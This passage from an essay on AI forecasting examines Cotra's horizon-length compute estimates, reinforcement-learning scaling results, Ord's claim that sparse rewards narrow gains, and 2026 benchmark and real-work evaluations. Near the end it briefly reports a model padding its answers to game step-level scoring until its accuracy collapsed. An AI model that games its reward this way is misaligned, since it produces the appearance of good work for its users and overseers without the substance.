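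Cotra guessed that a transformative model would perform about 10¹⁶ operations per subjective second, ten times her central estimate for the brain. If it had the same ratio of compute to parameters as existing networks, it would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain. She set K at 1,700 and α at 0.8, so the model would need 1,700 × (3 × 10¹⁴)^0.8, or about 6.5 × 10¹⁴, samples.

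If each sample takes one subjective second, training needs 10¹⁶ × 1 × 6.5 × 10¹⁴, or 6.5 × 10³⁰, operations. If each takes 1,000 seconds (17 minutes), the same model trained on the same number of samples needs a thousand times as many, or 6.5 × 10³³.

A developer with a fixed compute budget would have to choose a smaller model, though. F grows roughly in proportion to P, so compute is proportional to H · P^1.8, and the size of the largest model that compute C can train is proportional to (C/H)^0.56. Raising H from 1 to 1,000 makes that model about 46 times smaller. Cotra and Millidge therefore both expect sparse feedback to go with smaller models at a given compute budget. But in Cotra's framework more compute always justifies a larger model, while Millidge expects extra parameters to help little as long as the signal is scarce.

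Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty and considered values from one second to a billion seconds, or 32 years. The last column below uses the central values above with the middle of each range. The weights come from Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors*, a summary of the framework:

| Horizon | Range of H | Weight | Operations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 15% | 2 × 10³² |
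| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | 30% | 2 × 10³⁵ |
| Long | 12 days to 32 years | 20% | 2 × 10³⁸ |

Cotra gave the remaining weight to other estimates based on biology and to the possibility that all the estimates were too low. Her median date for when someone could afford the training was about 2050.

Cotra took long horizons seriously because she thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills as efficiently as a person does. Existing training methods are far less efficient. AlphaStar trained on 400,000 subjective years of StarCraft, while professional players train for a few years. Natural selection may have produced efficient learning by testing animals over whole generations, so training a model to learn efficiently might also need feedback over months or years. Cotra estimated that a model with 3 billion parameters could be trained to learn new video games as quickly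 as a person for about $200 million, assuming each sample takes an hour of play. With one-second samples, the same formula gives about $65,000.

One of Cotra's other estimates, based on the human genome, is much closer to Millidge's view. The genome holds about 750 megabytes, and evolution shaped it with very sparse feedback, so a model trained over long horizons may need only about 750 million parameters, even if it uses as much compute per second as a brain. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design such a network, which would have to use each parameter in millions of operations per step instead of the usual 1 to 100. She found another interpretation more plausible, in which the network has an ordinary, very large number of parameters but only a small part of its training data needs a long horizon. She was still somewhat sceptical, because this implied that learning to play new video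 games would have cost under $3 million, yet nobody had managed it by 2020.

### Mixing dense and sparse training

Language models now learn from dense prediction first and from sparse rewards later, a possibility Cotra considered. If a model learns nearly everything it needs from prediction, the effective horizon of the whole training process is short. But if even 1 per cent of the samples must last a year, the average sample lasts at least 3.7 days.

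She also tried a model in which a share q of the samples has the shortest horizon, a share q of the rest has a horizon ten times as long, and so on up to 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes when q is 0.8 and 4.4 years when q is 0.2. Nobody knows the right value of q, and lowering it from 0.8 to 0.2 raises the compute estimate by a factor of about 150,000.

A long task doesn't always need many long samples. Cotra imagines an agent with a complicated body that earns a reward only after moving left for 10,000 steps. Learning to move takes a lot of practice, but the feedback is quick. Learning to go left takes 10,000 steps per sample, but there is almost nothing to learn. If 9,999 samples out of 10,000 are about movement, the average horizon is

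(9,999 × 1 + 1 × 10,000) / 10,000 ≈ 2 steps.

*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* tentatively concludes that forecasters can't estimate a task's training compute from its length. Starting from a pretrained model or from easier versions of the task can greatly reduce the number of long samples needed, so the simple formula overestimates the compute. The review suggests estimating each stage of training separately, with its own horizon, but doesn't test this.

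### What the reinforcement-learning results add

Hilton and colleagues relate their experiments to Cotra's framework. The exponents for the best model size in RL, about 0.4 to 0.8, cover the range found for text and images, which supports using the same kind of formula for both. The coefficients vary enormously, as expected with a multiplier like H. For example, a network of a given size needs about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2 as on the digit-labelling task to be compute-efficient.

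Their digit experiment also suggests that Cotra's formula overstates how much training long horizons require. The number of samples grew as A + B·h, where A is the number needed to learn the task with immediate feedback. Suppose A is a million samples and B is 10,000. Lengthening the horizon h from 1 to 1,000 steps then raises the requirement from 1.01 million to 11 million samples, an 11-fold increase rather than 1,000-fold. At much longer horizons the requirement becomes proportional to h, but Hilton and colleagues don't know whether realistic tasks reach that point.

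The experiments changed only how far back the learning method gave credit, though, and the network still received a reward after every digit. Cotra's H also includes reward sparsity, which could push the compute needed for training back up. The experiments therefore can't show whether her estimates for long tasks were too high or too low overall.

Hilton and colleagues warn that the framework is very sensitive to the exponent b because it extrapolates so far. If compute rises a millionfold, the best model size grows 1,000-fold with b = 0.5, but only about 440-fold with the 0.44 that Zheng and colleagues measured in StarPilot.

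The gap widens over longer extrapolations. Zheng and colleagues' largest Craftax run used 10¹⁹ operations and about 12 million parameters. Extending the trend from there to Cotra's 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters gives 6 × 10³³ operations with b = 0.5 and about 100 times as many with b = 0.44. Exponents of 0.8 and 0.4, the ends of Hilton and colleagues' range, give 2 × 10²⁸ and 3 × 10³⁷ operations. These differ by nine orders of magnitude, as much as Cotra's whole range for H. Current measurements of RL scaling are far too imprecise for such a forecast.

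Cotra's median date of 2050 now looks much too late, probably more because she underestimated the growth of effective compute than because of the horizon. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, she and a later forecaster, Tom Davidson, expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year. It grew 10.7-fold a year, mostly because better algorithms tripled the value of each operation every year. Putting the measured growth rates into Davidson's version of the model moves its date for human-level AI from 2043 to 2030.

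The choice of horizon still affects the forecast, though faster growth in compute has made it less important. Going from a 32-second horizon to a one-year horizon multiplies the compute needed by a million, which takes about 11 years of growth at the rate Cotra expected and about 6 at the measured rate. Astral Codex Ten says the choice hardly matters, because keeping only a horizon of hours to days gives almost the same date as Cotra's weighted average. But the dates are close because her short and long estimates roughly cancel out, and someone confident in either one would get a different date.

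### Did scarce information cost breadth?

Ord drew a different conclusion from the shortage of bits in his October 2025 article for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. He predicted that RL would still make models very good at the skills developers trained, but would improve them less at everything else. DeepMind's early game-playing agents, for example, became superhuman at single Atari games, but learning one game usually made it harder to learn another. Pretraining, by contrast, covered thousands of subjects that nobody had specifically chosen, so a better score in one area usually came with improvements elsewhere. Ord expected fewer of these wider improvements as developers relied more on RL, so he thought progress on targeted benchmarks would mean less than before.

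AI gained this depth faster than almost anyone expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with the results. Todd predicted a score of 32 per cent on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, and AI reached 94 per cent by September. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, the prediction was 23 per cent by the end of 2026, and AI reached 53 per cent a year early. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

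A program can often check the answers in mathematics and programming, so these results fit Ord's prediction about depth but provide little evidence about breadth. Todd also notes that AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment, but most forecasters had expected that, and businesses can be slow to adopt even a very general technology.

Tests of ordinary office work are more informative. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gave models some of Epoch AI's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and marked the results by the same standards as people's work. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent. The November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), tested six models, and none met the standard for an employee. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below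 Fable 5.2, although the two were roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. Ord had expected models with similar benchmark scores to differ in their ability at other work.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. This is close to Ord's prediction, but some evidence fits it less well. If Epoch AI used comparable tasks and marking in both rounds, Fable's score rose by 17 points in a single update, so open-ended work was improving quickly too. Performance can also be uneven across subjects with checkable answers. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index but scored 164 on its software index, behind Fable 5.1's 167.

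None of this shows that scarce information caused the gap. Between 2025 and 2026, laboratories changed their data, training tasks and model sizes along with the amount of reward training, and outsiders can't separate the effects. A simpler explanation is that developers train more on mathematics because they can check the answers, which makes it easy to reward. That would make a model lopsided even if each attempt supplied thousands of bits. Benchmarks add to the apparent gap because, as Hong and colleagues point out, they often cover only tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train for them.

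In Tan and colleagues' more controlled experiments, reward training on mathematics helped with other mathematics but did little for programming or science. This supports Ord's claim that the gains are narrow. But Tan and colleagues didn't compare sparse rewards with denser feedback on the same problems, so their results don't show that a shortage of bits made the gains narrow.

### Where extra compute should go

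Millidge's view implies that a developer should use a larger model for pretraining, where the signal is dense, but not for an agent that learns from rewards alone. The scaling laws for RL suggest enlarging that agent too, while using slightly more of the extra compute for practice than for size. For language models, the two views lead to similar plans because both allow for a large pretrained model. In Shen and colleagues' chess experiments, adding reward training gave no reason to choose a smaller one.

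**More attempts per problem.** If breadth is the scarce resource, as Ord thinks, developers should spread their attempts over many problems and subjects. Spreading attempts also raises the limit on how many bits the rewards can supply. If a developer makes 512 attempts at problems that each have a single correct answer, the limit is 16 × log₂ 33, or 81, bits for 32 attempts at each of 16 problems. For 8 attempts at each of 64 problems, it is 64 × log₂ 9, or 203. But the limit is a poor guide when success is rare, because all eight attempts at a problem may fail and leave the model with nothing to learn from. Extra attempts at a problem are therefore worthwhile when the model nearly always fails and more attempts would yield some successes, but much less so when it already gets a mixture of results.

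**Denser feedback.** In Cotra's formula, cutting the horizon H to a tenth has the same effect as using ten times the compute. A developer could then train a model about 3.6 times as large with the same compute, so better feedback would be a reason to use more parameters. Cotra suggested several ways to shorten the horizon. People can reward early steps that they expect to pay off later, and a small model trained on their judgements can then score far more attempts than they could. Developers can also use a program to combine many short steps of reasoning and train the model to imitate the result, as AlphaZero is trained to imitate its own search.

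Ord suggested partial credit for the same purpose. The quality of the extra feedback also matters. Thinking Machines Lab made training much faster by using a teacher that gave feedback on each token. In Gernitis's experiment, scoring each step led the model to pad its answers until its accuracy collapsed.
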